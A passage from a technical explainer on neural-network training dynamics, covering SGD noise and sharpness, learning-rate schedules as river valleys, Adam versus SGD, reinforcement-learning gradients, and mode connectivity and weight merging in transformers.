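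In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) derived an equation for the drift over about η⁻² steps, for any pattern of noise, in the limit of small learning rates. They also showed that the drift can improve predictions on new data. In their example, only κ of d inputs matter, and the model represents each coefficient through products of weights, much as the two-weight network does. The number of training examples that label-noise SGD needs grows as κ ln d, even with large initial weights, whereas the number needed by gradient descent in the lazy regime grows as d.

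These results do not automatically carry over to ordinary SGD. According to Damian and colleagues, mini-batch SGD stays stuck if it starts at a poor minimum with zero loss, because there is no noise to move it. Wu, Wang and Fazel caution in their tutorial *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2025) that for general SGD the penalty depends on the noise covariance.

### When SGD prefers sharp minima

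Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD prefers minima with little gradient noise, which are not always flat. Their starting point is an earlier result that SGD with a small learning rate behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(w) + (η/4) E[‖g‖²]

where g is the mini-batch gradient. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, so the added term measures only noise. Among equally good minima, SGD should therefore choose the one with the smallest total gradient variance.

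They solved this problem exactly for deep linear networks with noisy labels. A network with one hidden unit and two outputs is enough to show the effect. The input x is +1 or −1, the hidden weight is b, and the outputs are a₁bx and a₂bx. The correct outputs are x and 0, plus label noise with variances s₁² and s₂². At every minimum, a₁b = 1 and a₂ = 0. With half the summed squared error as the loss:

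- The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is a₁² + 2b².
- The total gradient variance for a batch size of one is s₁²(a₁² + b²) + s₂²b².

If both outputs are equally noisy, the two quantities are proportional and SGD tends toward the flattest minimum, where the eigenvalues add up to about 2.83. If s₁² is 0.01 and s₂² is 1, the variance is lowest at b² ≈ 0.1 and a₁² ≈ 10, where the eigenvalues add up to about 10.25. Errors on the noisier output reach the weights through b, so SGD shrinks b and enlarges a₁ to compensate. As s₁² approaches zero, the minimum that SGD tends toward becomes arbitrarily sharp.

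Xu and colleagues also found in experiments that nonlinear networks, including transformers, reached sharper solutions when the label noise was more uneven. The drift towards sharper minima stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch training, which is good evidence that noise caused it. These findings are compatible with Damian, Ma and Lee's theorem for squared error, because the theorem covers a network with a single output and equally strong noise on every label, where the noise cannot be uneven between outputs. The dispute is therefore largely about how closely gradient noise follows curvature on real data. Layer-by-layer measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two are strongly related in ordinary image classifiers, but this is not guaranteed for every data set.

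### Choosing a valley early

The drift theories describe what happens after training has reached a low loss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied an earlier stage, when the barriers between valleys are still low. They trained small networks on images of handwritten digits with SGD, saved the weights at many points, and continued from each point with full-batch gradient descent, which has no mini-batch noise. Each of these runs settled in the valley that SGD had occupied when the weights were saved.

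Up to a certain time, continuations from later points reached flatter minima with lower test loss. Continuations started after that time all made nearly the same mistakes on test images, which indicates that SGD had already settled into one valley. The researchers call this freezing, and it usually happened by the time the network classified every training image correctly.

They then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each setting. A higher η/B delayed freezing, even after they allowed for the different step sizes, and led to flatter final solutions.

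A simple model with two equally deep valleys reproduced this pattern. Noise is weaker in the flatter valley, so the weights leave it less often. As training continues, both valleys become flatter and the barrier between them rises, until the weights can no longer cross. Stronger noise lets the weights keep crossing for longer, so they have more chances to end up in the flatter valley. This process avoids the exponentially long waiting times of the long-run theory because the weights move between valleys before the barrier is high.

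The experiments are less informative about performance on new data because test accuracy hardly varied on this easy task. The model also assumes that noise increases with curvature, which can be false when label noise is uneven. "Do flat minima generalise better?" discusses whether flatter minima perform better on new data.

### Training without noise

If mini-batch noise were essential for good solutions, full-batch training should always do worse. Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a standard image network, ResNet-18. Their SGD baseline used batches of 128 and reached 95.70% accuracy on held-out images. With the same settings but all 50,000 images in each batch, accuracy fell to 75.42%. They then closed the gap in stages:

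| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| As above, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| As above, with a gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| As above, with the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

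Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length, which kept the steps from becoming too large during loss spikes. With clipping, full-batch training reached a training loss similar to SGD's, so most of the original gap came from poor optimisation. Adding the penalty removed the rest. The penalty is the same (η/4)E[‖g‖²] term that describes SGD's bias towards minima with little gradient noise, but computed on fixed blocks of images instead of random batches. Adding it to SGD made no significant difference, presumably because SGD already has this bias.

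Some randomness remained in these runs because the training program randomly flipped and cropped the images. To remove it, the researchers prepared ten altered copies of each image in advance. Full-batch training on this fixed set reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD.

Random sampling is therefore not necessary for good performance on this task. But the effects of mini-batches may still matter, since full-batch training needed an explicit penalty to imitate one of them. It also needed ten times as many passes through the data as SGD. Adding one form of random noise to the full-batch gradient lowered accuracy to 61.41%, and adding another raised it only to 79.25%.

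### When each example appears once

The experiments above reuse the same training data many times, but language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that noise plays a different role when data isn't repeated. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic set of five million images, and GPT-2-small, an early language model, on web text. They also trained a larger image network on ImageNet for ten passes, randomly altering the images to approximate fresh data.

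With repeated data, large batches lowered the loss faster at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss on new data. With fresh data, larger batches did better after any given number of steps. Small batches were useful there because each step took less computation, not because they led to better solutions.

The researchers proposed that noisy runs follow roughly the same "golden path" as noiseless gradient descent, with random deviations around it. To test this, they switched a run from small batches to large ones partway through. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, in some cases shifted in time. Switching to small batches raised the loss in a similar way. Once the noise was equalised, the networks also computed similar functions.

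For a quadratic loss, this behaviour follows from the update rule. The random error averages to zero, so each step multiplies the mean of x by (1 − ηh), as it would without noise. The noise only adds a spread around that mean. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, and Vyas and colleagues acknowledge artificial examples in which noise changes where training ends up. They also do not claim that the runs stay close in weight space, partly because a network can compute the same function with its units in a different order.

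The difference probably arises because repeated data allow more solutions that have low training loss but perform differently on new data, and the noise affects which one the network reaches. With fresh data, every mini-batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population loss gradient, so the network cannot lower its loss by memorising a fixed set of examples. This explanation is incomplete, because weight decay still improved some of the single-pass runs, even though one might expect it to matter only when a network can overfit.

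Later work on language models mostly studies how noise affects efficiency. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) accepts the result for single-pass training and studies why increasing the batch size during training helps. But noise can still affect the choice of optimiser. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that plain SGD, which usually does much worse than Adam on language models, was competitive at GPT-2 scale with small batches and carefully tuned momentum and clipping.

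## How do the weights of large language models move?

Developers usually stop pretraining a language model while its loss is still falling. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* that training to convergence would be wasteful, because a larger model trained on less text would do better with the same amount of computation. In such a run the weights never settle at a minimum, so how fast they move downhill matters more than which minimum SGD tends to reach.

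The learning rate largely controls that speed, and developers change it during a run according to a schedule. The common cosine schedule lowers it gradually along half a cosine wave, so developers must fix the length of the run in advance. The newer warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the learning rate over the first steps, holds it constant for as long as developers like, and then cuts it quickly, typically over the last tenth of the run. The loss stays above that of a cosine run during the constant phase, then drops sharply as the learning rate falls, often ending below the cosine run's loss.

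### A river in a valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this curve by conjecturing that the pretraining loss resembles a deep valley with steep walls and a river that descends slowly along its floor. Formally, the river is a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest eigenvector of the Hessian, while the loss curves upward strongly in every other direction.

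The simplest loss with this shape comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*:

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

The position along the river is y, and the position across the valley is x. The first term is the height of the floor, and the second is the extra loss from being on a wall. Each step of SGD lowers the floor term by about η times the square of the floor's slope. Mini-batch noise keeps x jittering, which adds about ησ²/4 to the loss regardless of the curvature a, as calculated in "What does the randomness of mini-batches do?" A higher learning rate therefore speeds up progress along the river but also keeps the weights higher up the walls.

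Suppose the floor starts at height 0 with a slope of 0.01, and the curvature and the noise variance are both 1.

| Run | Floor | Extra loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps at η = 0.1 | −0.010 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 steps at η = 0.01 | −0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000 steps at η = 0.1, then 200 at η = 0.01 | −0.010 | 0.003 | −0.007 |

After 1,000 steps, the fast run has a higher loss than the slow one, although it has travelled ten times as far down the river. Lowering the learning rate then reduces its loss within 200 steps, making that progress visible.

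The two-weight network's loss landscape also becomes a river valley if its curve of minima is given a slight slope. *Through the River* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss ½(ab − 1)² + ln(1 + e^(−a)), which falls slowly along the curve ab = 1 as a increases. The valley also narrows, with its sharpness rising from about 4 at a = 2 to about 16 at a = 4, so a run with a fixed learning rate η eventually reaches the sharpness limit of 2/η.

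Wen and colleagues prove that the sum of the learning rates so far determines SGD's progress along the river, and that SGD has an extra loss proportional to the current learning rate. Their theorem for SGD assumes a straight river and noise only across the valley, but they conjecture that it holds more generally.

### Testing the picture

To look for a valley in a real model, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate and saved it after 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between the two weight vectors, as expected if both points lie on the valley's walls. They then trained from the first point on 5 billion tokens with a falling learning rate. The loss decreased smoothly along the line from the start of that run to its end. Neither line had a hump, which would have been evidence against the valley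 picture.

Noisy weights in an ordinary bowl would also produce a dip, so a dip alone doesn't show that there is a river. But a longer constant phase should improve the loss after decay only in a river valley, and it did so in training runs with models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. Wen and colleagues cut the learning rate shortly before 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, returning to the high rate immediately after each cut. At all three points, the loss was within 0.006 of the loss from a separate cosine run of the same length. Varying the length of the decay between 8% and 12% of the run made little difference.

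Repeating the cosine schedule within a single run did worse, by about 0.04 for the model with 0.6 billion weights. The researchers suspect that spending a long time at low learning rates makes a model less suitable for further training. (The section "Can two models with the same loss behave differently?" covers the effects of decay on later fine-tuning.)

Loss spikes fit the valley model less well. When the decay began soon after a spike, the final loss was typically at least 0.01 higher. In a smooth valley, a short decay should return the weights to the floor from wherever the noise had carried them, so the landscape around a spike is presumably more complicated.

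Liu and colleagues tested the prediction that the extra loss is proportional to the learning rate. They trained GPT-2 small for 10,000 steps and varied only the final learning rate η_min after a decay of 1,000 steps. For the larger values, the validation loss followed a straight line:

loss = 3.145 + 110 η_min

The line gives 3.211 for a final learning rate of 0.0006 and 3.178 for 0.0003. Its slope gives an estimate of about 5 million steep directions, equal to 4% of the number of weights in the model. The estimate is rough because the calculation assumes a simpler optimiser than Adam and the same noise in every steep direction.

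The straight line did not fit at the lowest rates. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose at lower final rates. A low learning rate also slows the weights' descent from the walls, so if the rate falls too quickly, they stop moving before they reach the floor.

For a valley with a single curvature, both research groups derive the same best schedule. One step changes the variance of x by a quadratic function of the new learning rate. The change is zero if the rate stays at η, because the jitter has settled, and zero if the rate is 0, because nothing moves. The variance therefore falls fastest halfway between, so the best first move is to halve the learning rate at once. After that it should fall as

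η(t) = (η/2) / (1 + aηt/2)

With a = 1 and η = 0.1, it starts at 0.05 and reaches 0.01 after 80 steps. In the long run it is proportional to 1/t, like the textbook rates that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions.

### Where the steep walls might come from

Wen and colleagues trace the valley to the fact that some words are much easier to predict than others. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the model must predict a resident's name from the city. They prove that at the best solution, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues for one city's part of the loss equals

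U = 1 − Σ Pⱼ²

where Pⱼ is the share of residents with name j. If 99% of residents have the same name, U is about 0.02. If ten names are equally common, it is 0.9. Predictable facts thus produce gentle slopes and real uncertainty produces steep walls.

If so, a model should learn predictable facts during the constant phase and get uncertain predictions right during decay. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on sentences about the cities, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. The falling rate helped more for cities with more varied names (rank correlation 0.388), while the constant rate did slightly better for the predictable cities. This moderately supports the explanation, but the sentences were artificial. Words in ordinary text also differ in many other ways that could affect the curvature.

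### Reaching the floor without decay

If the weights jitter on both sides of a river, their average should lie closer to it. In the example with η = 0.1, averaging the last 200 positions reduces the extra loss from 0.025 to about 0.0024. But the average lags about 100 steps behind the current position along the river, which adds 0.001 to the loss. The total loss after 1,000 steps is about −0.0066, almost as low as after 200 further steps at the lower learning rate.

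Averaging doesn't disturb the training run, so developers can check the model's progress at any time. But it requires a second copy of the weights. Song and colleagues point out that the copy takes up over 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, even at 16-bit precision.

The schedule-free method builds the average into the optimiser. It uses three weight vectors, which it updates as follows:

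- z(t+1) = z(t) − ηΔ(t), where Δ(t) is the update computed from the gradient at y(t)
- x(t) = (1 − 1/t) x(t−1) + z(t)/t, the running average of all z so far
- y(t) = (1 − β) z(t) + β x(t), a point between the other two

The finished model is x. Song and colleagues report that, with Adam-style updates, the method needs no more memory than ordinary AdamW. They trained models with 124 million weights using each method at a constant learning rate. At several points during training, they branched off a short AdamW run whose learning rate decayed from a low starting value, so that the weights would move down the walls but hardly along the river. This sharply lowered the AdamW model's loss but barely improved the schedule-free model, which suggests that the schedule-free model was already near the floor.

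The result held at β = 0.95, but at 0.1 and 0.5 the short decay lowered the loss considerably, so x had not been following the river. In those runs, the intermediate point y had a lower loss than x, and an average of y had a lower loss still. Song and colleagues therefore propose a modified method that is less sensitive to β.

### Momentum, Adam and Muon

Almost all language-model training uses more elaborate updates than plain SGD. With g as the mini-batch gradient, momentum keeps a decaying sum m of past gradients:

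m ← βm + g, then w ← w − ηm

Gradients that keep pointing the same way add up, and gradients that alternate in sign largely cancel. In a river valley, this speeds up movement along the floor and dampens jumps between the walls.

Adam keeps a decaying average of each weight's gradient and another of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays constant, the ratio m/√v approaches +1 or −1, so the weight moves by about η per step whether the gradient is 1 or 0.001. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the weight moves little. AdamW adds weight decay.

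Muon evens out the singular values of each weight matrix's update, as described in "Why does training progress in stages?" If M is the average of past gradients, written as UΣVᵀ with the singular values in Σ, the step is

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

A short series of matrix multiplications, called the Newton–Schulz iteration, approximates UVᵀ without computing the singular values. Programmers usually apply Muon only to the hidden layers and train the input and output layers with Adam.

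### Why Adam usually beats SGD

SGD can compete with Adam on language models if the batches are small. The main experiments in *Is your batch size the problem?* trained a model with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned both optimisers. SGD used momentum and gradient clipping. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Batch size (sequences) | Adam perplexity | SGD perplexity | Difference in loss |
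|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.81 |

The comparison undermines several popular explanations of Adam's advantage, because they don't involve the batch size.

One of these is class imbalance. A few words make up much of any text, while most are rare. A word that appears a thousand times less often than another contributes far less to the average gradient, so SGD learns it more slowly. Adam's rescaling partly corrects for this. At a batch size of 1,024, SGD fell furthest behind Adam on rare tokens, though it was also worse on common ones. At a batch size of 64, SGD was no longer especially weak on rare tokens, even though the text was just as unbalanced.

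Another explanation for the gap between Adam and SGD is uneven curvature. The layers of a transformer differ greatly in curvature, but SGD uses the same learning rate for all of them. The sharpest layer limits that rate, so the flatter layers learn slowly. Experiments with a nine-variable quadratic loss support part of this account. The gap was larger when each block of variables had its own scale of curvature than when every block mixed the same scales. But in both cases, larger batches helped Adam and not SGD.

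At large batch sizes, Adam's steps also tend to point in directions where the loss curves less than it does along SGD's. But when SGD did well with small batches, the curvature along its steps was similar to Adam's, so low curvature seems to accompany good training rather than explain why one optimiser achieves it. The direction of the steps does matter. At a batch size of 1,024, steps with Adam's direction and SGD's length worked about as well as Adam, while steps with SGD's direction and Adam's length worked about as badly as SGD.

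The number of steps explains much of the effect of batch size. With a fixed amount of text, a batch 16 times larger leaves a sixteenth as many steps. The average SGD step stays the same, because a larger batch only makes the gradient less noisy. Adam can benefit more from the cleaner gradient. The reason is easiest to see in the simplified Adam that moves each weight by η according to its gradient's sign. If the gradient has mean μ and single-example standard deviation s, the average movement is

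η · erf(√(B/2) · μ/s)

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. For μ/s = 0.01, the average step is 0.064η with a batch size of 64 and 0.25η with a batch size of 1,024. Each step makes about four times as much progress because it has the right sign more often.

SGD should therefore catch up with Adam if it gets enough steps, and it did. It finished ahead of Adam on a model with 410 million weights, trained for 500,000 steps with batches of 8 sequences, and on a model with 1 billion weights, trained for 850,000 steps with batches of 16.

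Marek and colleagues also removed momentum. With a batch size of one, plain SGD matched AdamW on a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 10 billion tokens. The AdamW run used a batch size of 512 and untuned standard settings, so this comparison may favor SGD. On a model with 124 million weights, where they tuned the learning rate of both, SGD was slightly worse. In a much larger search with a 30-million-weight model, SGD, Adam, Muon and a memory-saving variant of Adam all reached similar losses at the smallest batch sizes, and the gaps between them widened as the batch size increased.

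The loss x + 10y², which has a gentle slope along x and steep walls along y, illustrates the role of momentum. Suppose the weights must travel a distance of 1 along x. With 100 steps, a learning rate of 0.01 is enough, and each step shrinks y by a fifth. With only ten steps, the learning rate must be 0.1, which is exactly the stability limit for y, so the weights bounce between the walls without getting closer to the floor. Momentum dampens this bouncing, which doesn't happen with the 100 smaller steps.

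Adam also needs a different β₂ when batches are small. The average v should cover the same amount of text whatever the batch size, so a β₂ of 0.95 at batch size 512 corresponds to 0.9999 at batch size 1. Marek and colleagues show that an earlier finding that small batches hurt Adam came largely from leaving β₂ unchanged.

SGD is still impractical for the largest models. Batches of one or two sequences reduced hardware efficiency by 30% to 70% in the tests, and training on a large cluster can require batches of many millions of tokens.

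### No single cause

In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to images, molecules and DNA. They again gave SGD momentum and clipping, tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimisers, and compared the final training loss.

| Network and data | Batch size | Better optimiser | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT with 50 million weights, web text | 1,024 | Adam | 0.312 |
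| Same network with convolutions in place of attention, web text | 1,024 | Adam | 0.454 |
| GPT, human DNA read letter by letter | 256 | Adam | 0.127 |
| Vision transformer with 18 million weights, ImageNet-21K | 256 | SGD | 0.851 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K | 1,024 | SGD | 0.797 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21K | 1,024 | Adam | 0.925 |

The letters of DNA are almost equally common, so Adam's advantage there cannot come from rare words. Adam also did better than SGD on the convolutional network, so its advantage does not require attention. SGD did better on the vision transformer, even though that network has attention and very different kinds of layers. The last two networks process the same images, and three changes to ResNet-50 were enough to reverse the result. One of these changes only replaced max(0, x) with a smoother function.

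Uneven layers still play some part in language models. When Zhang and colleagues used Adam only for the output layer of the 50-million-weight GPT and SGD for everything else, the gap shrank by 69%. Using Adam for the input and normalisation layers too reduced the gap to 0.036.

In most of their settings, SGD did better below a certain batch size and Adam did better above it. This crossover was much larger for images than for text, which helps explain why SGD has long worked well in image recognition. But Adam did better on DNA even with a batch size of one, and SGD did better with ResNet-50 even at 65,536.

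Zhang and colleagues also derive conditions under which a crossover should occur, using the overall curvature, the gradient noise and the number of weights. They compare upper limits on how long simplified versions of the two methods take to converge. Real runs can converge much faster than these limits, so the derivation shows that a crossover is plausible but cannot be used to predict where it will be.

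The number of steps is probably the most important factor for language models, because changing it can change which optimiser does better on the same network and text. The data and the architecture determine how much worse SGD does when it has too few steps. It is less clear whether this also holds for Muon, since Zhang and colleagues did not test it and large-scale projects use different versions of it.

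All these training runs used models with at most 1.3 billion weights, and the test for a valley between two saved weight vectors used a model with only 124 million. Repeating that test on a far larger model would take little compute, but it requires copies of the weights saved during training. Developers of closed models do not release any weights, so outside researchers cannot check whether those models also follow a river.

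### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, many developers continue with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If p(z) is the probability that a model with weights w gives answer z, and r(z) is the reward for it, the aim is to maximise the expected reward:

J(w) = Σ p(z) r(z)

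In reinforcement learning, the gradient of the expected reward J(w) is the average of r(z)∇ln p(z) over the model's own answers z, where r(z) is an answer's reward and p(z) is the probability that the model gives it. We can still picture a landscape whose height is −J(w). But unlike pretraining text, the examples change as the weights move, because the model generates them.

This creates plateaus. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and has one adjustable number θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 if p is 0.001. Fine-tuning on a written solution instead minimises −ln p, whose slope has size 1 − p, or 0.999. Reward-based training must also estimate its slope from sampled attempts, and if every attempt fails, the estimate is zero. With 64 attempts, this happens about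 94% of the time.

The new landscape also has many equally good solutions, because the expected reward does not depend on which correct answer the model gives. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and only the first two are correct. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the slope for that score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.4. The slopes are 0.18, 0.06 and −0.24. The score of the more likely correct answer rises fastest, so gradient ascent moves towards a model that gives that answer at least 75% of the time.

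The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), is the usual measure of how far the output probabilities p have moved from the original probabilities q. For this reinforcement learning run, it ends between 0.92 and 1.20. If developers instead fine-tune the model on texts that always contain the second answer, it ends at 2.30. Both models earn the full reward, but reinforcement learning keeps the model closer to the original because it strengthens answers the model already gives.

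Staying close could help a model keep its earlier abilities. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) addresses why online reinforcement learning, which trains on the current model's own answers, causes less forgetting. The three-answer example suggests one possible reason, but it lets every probability change separately. In a language model, the same weights affect the answers to many questions, so a small change in the answers to the training questions could still cause larger changes in the answers to others.

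The distance between outputs is also a poor measure of the distance between weights. The two-weight network can move from (1, 1) to (4, ¼) without changing its output, and a small step across the valley can change the output a lot. To measure how far and in which directions reinforcement learning moves a model, researchers need its weights from before and after that stage, and for closed models only the developers have both.

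## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same solution?

Two training runs with different random starting weights end at different points in weight space. The two points may still be versions of one solution, since many weight vectors compute the same function. To investigate, researchers move in a straight line from one weight vector to the other and record how far the loss rises on the way. For weight vectors w_A and w_B, the loss barrier is

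barrier = max over α of [L((1 − α)w_A + αw_B) − (1 − α)L(w_A) − αL(w_B)]

where α runs from 0 to 1. The subtracted terms describe a loss that changes evenly from one end to the other. If the barrier is close to zero, the two models are linearly mode connected ("mode" here means a solution), and researchers usually say that they lie in the same basin. Developers can then merge the models by averaging their weights.

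### The same function at different weights

In the two-weight network, (2, ½) and (−2, −½) both give an output equal to the input. The points on the line between them are s(2, ½), with s going from 1 to −1, and the loss there is ½(s² − 1)². The loss reaches its peak of ½ at s = 0, the saddle at the origin, so the barrier is ½. A curved path also has to cross this barrier, because the weight a must pass through zero to change sign, and at a = 0 the output is zero and the loss is ½. But flipping both signs of (−2, −½) gives (2, ½) without changing the network's function, which removes the barrier.

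A change to the weights that leaves the function the same is called a symmetry. Another symmetry, scaling one weight up and the other down by the same factor, moves the two-weight network along its curve of minima, for example from (4, ¼) to (¼, 4). The loss stays at zero along the curve but rises on the straight line between those two points. At the line's midpoint, (2.125, 2.125), the output is about 4.5 instead of 1 and the loss is about 6.2. On the line between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), the loss peaks at about 300.

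*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same stretching can make barriers arbitrarily large in a much wider class of networks. The result applies when the last hidden layer has a response function like max(0, x), for which scaling the input scales the output, and some weight vector fits the data perfectly. Under one further condition, reordering the units of that layer does not remove these barriers. The proof relies on solutions with enormous weights. If the weights stay below a fixed size, the barrier between solutions that differ only by this rescaling is bounded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the set of minima, which would explain why barriers are often low in practice.

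### Reordering the neurons

Reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change a network's output, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer with 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, and nothing makes two training runs settle on the same one. Averaging the weights of two networks with different orders can destroy what both have learned. Suppose one network computes max(0, x) − max(0, y) using two hidden units, and another computes the same function with the units swapped. In the averaged network, both units compute max(0, (x + y)/2), and each unit's output weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the output is always zero.

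In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found that curves of almost constant loss connect independently trained networks, as Zhao and colleagues recount. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues found that a straight line is enough if the two networks share a short initial period of training. Entezari and colleagues then conjectured that in wide enough networks, reordering the neurons brings almost any two SGD solutions into the same basin.

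Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa supported the conjecture with Git Re-Basin, a set of methods for finding a good order. One method looks for the order that brings the two weight vectors closest together, but it needed very wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its normal width and VGG-16 four times. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that barriers between ResNet-20 networks of normal and double width stayed large after reordering.

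At the largest widths, reordering may not be necessary. Ito and colleagues averaged pairs of ResNet-20 models at 32 times the normal width without matching any neurons. Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points when they matched the neurons first. Averaging also made the outputs too small, which raises the loss without changing the predicted class. After they multiplied all outputs by one fitted constant, the loss barrier was 0.09.

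They attribute this to the low rank of the trained weight matrices. In a very wide network, each model's layers barely respond to signals from the other model. The averaged network therefore carries both models' signals side by side, halving them at every layer, and outputs a scaled-down sum of the two models' outputs. It acts like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined. Low rank appears to be essential, because direct averaging stopped working when the researchers raised the rank by weakening the weight decay.

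### The symmetries of transformers

Reordering alone doesn't work well for transformers, which have many more symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort them into four classes:

- Permutations reorder hidden units or attention heads.
- Semi-permutations also divide the work of one unit or head among several. This leaves the function unchanged for attention heads and for units that compute max(0, x).
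- Orthogonal transformations rotate or reflect the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. All layers must use the same rotation.
- Invertible transformations multiply one matrix by M and the next by the inverse of M. They apply inside an attention head, where some pairs of matrices matter only through their product, just as the two-weight network depends only on ab.

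Theus and colleagues trained two small six-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on a collection of books, then tried several ways of matching them.

| Matching method | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| None | 4.35 |
| Matching units by their activity | 4.04 |
| Reordering only, learned from the loss | 1.58 |
| Reordering and rotation, chosen to make the weights similar | 1.57 |
| Reordering and rotation, learned from the loss | 0.41 |

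The learned methods mix the first model with a transformed copy of the second, in random proportions between 40:60 and 60:40, and adjust the transformation by gradient descent to lower the mixture's loss. The copy always computes the same function as the second model, so training changes only its position in weight space. Most of the improvement over matching by similar weights came from small corrections to the rotation, while the order of heads and units hardly changed.

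With small image transformers, this method reduced the barrier from 1.69 to 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.46 to 0.00 on CIFAR-100. The language models did not quite reach a common basin. Their barrier was 0.41, which means that perplexity at the worst point on the line is about 50% higher than at the ends.

### Models with billions of weights

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended learned matching to much larger models. They transform both models instead of only one, which makes the search easier, although a single transformation of one model can always achieve the same result. For a Pythia model with 160 million weights, transforming both lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18.

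They used published pairs of models with the same architecture and measured the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their formula subtracts the plain average of the two endpoint losses, which makes little difference when those losses are similar.

| Pair of models | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
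| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

For the largest Pythia pair, the worst model on the line has a perplexity about 20% above that of the end points, while for OLMo it is more than four times that of the end points. Size alone therefore does not determine the barrier. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initial weights and the course of training also matter, but they did not test these separately. A better search might also find a lower barrier for OLMo.

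The two Pythia models in each pair are unusually similar, because the same developers trained both on the same text, with duplicates removed for one of them. The two Hugging Face models were trained on quite different text, and the barrier between them is about three times as high as the barrier between the largest Pythia pair. Li and Shen also do not report whether the models in a pair started from the same random weights.

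Another complication is that the matching itself used WikiText. For the 6.9-billion-weight pair, perplexity is about 13 at both ends, falls below 10 a tenth of the way along the line from either end, and rises to 15.7 in the middle. The dips are absent without matching. They probably appear because the transformations affect every mixture but leave the end points unchanged, so training the transformations on WikiText also adapts the mixtures to that text. The rotation alone has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers in a model of this width. The loss rises by about 0.48 from the bottom of the dips to the middle, compared with 0.18 from the end points.

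The merged models also lost abilities that the WikiText loss does not measure. For the 1-billion-weight pair, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 83.9% to 64.4%. On two-choice questions about everyday physics, it fell from 71.0% to 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Averaging without matching did even worse, at 35.5% and 54.4%. Li and Shen think that matching on more text might preserve more ability. Their results show that independently trained language models can lie surprisingly close to a common basin, but merging them this way still did serious damage.

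### Do AdamW and Muon find different solutions?

The choice of optimiser can restrict which solutions training reaches. With weight decay λ, AdamW can converge only to weights with absolute values of at most 1/λ, and Muon only to weight matrices with singular values of at most 1/λ. When λ = 1, a 2 × 2 matrix of ones satisfies AdamW's condition but not Muon's, because its largest singular value is 2.

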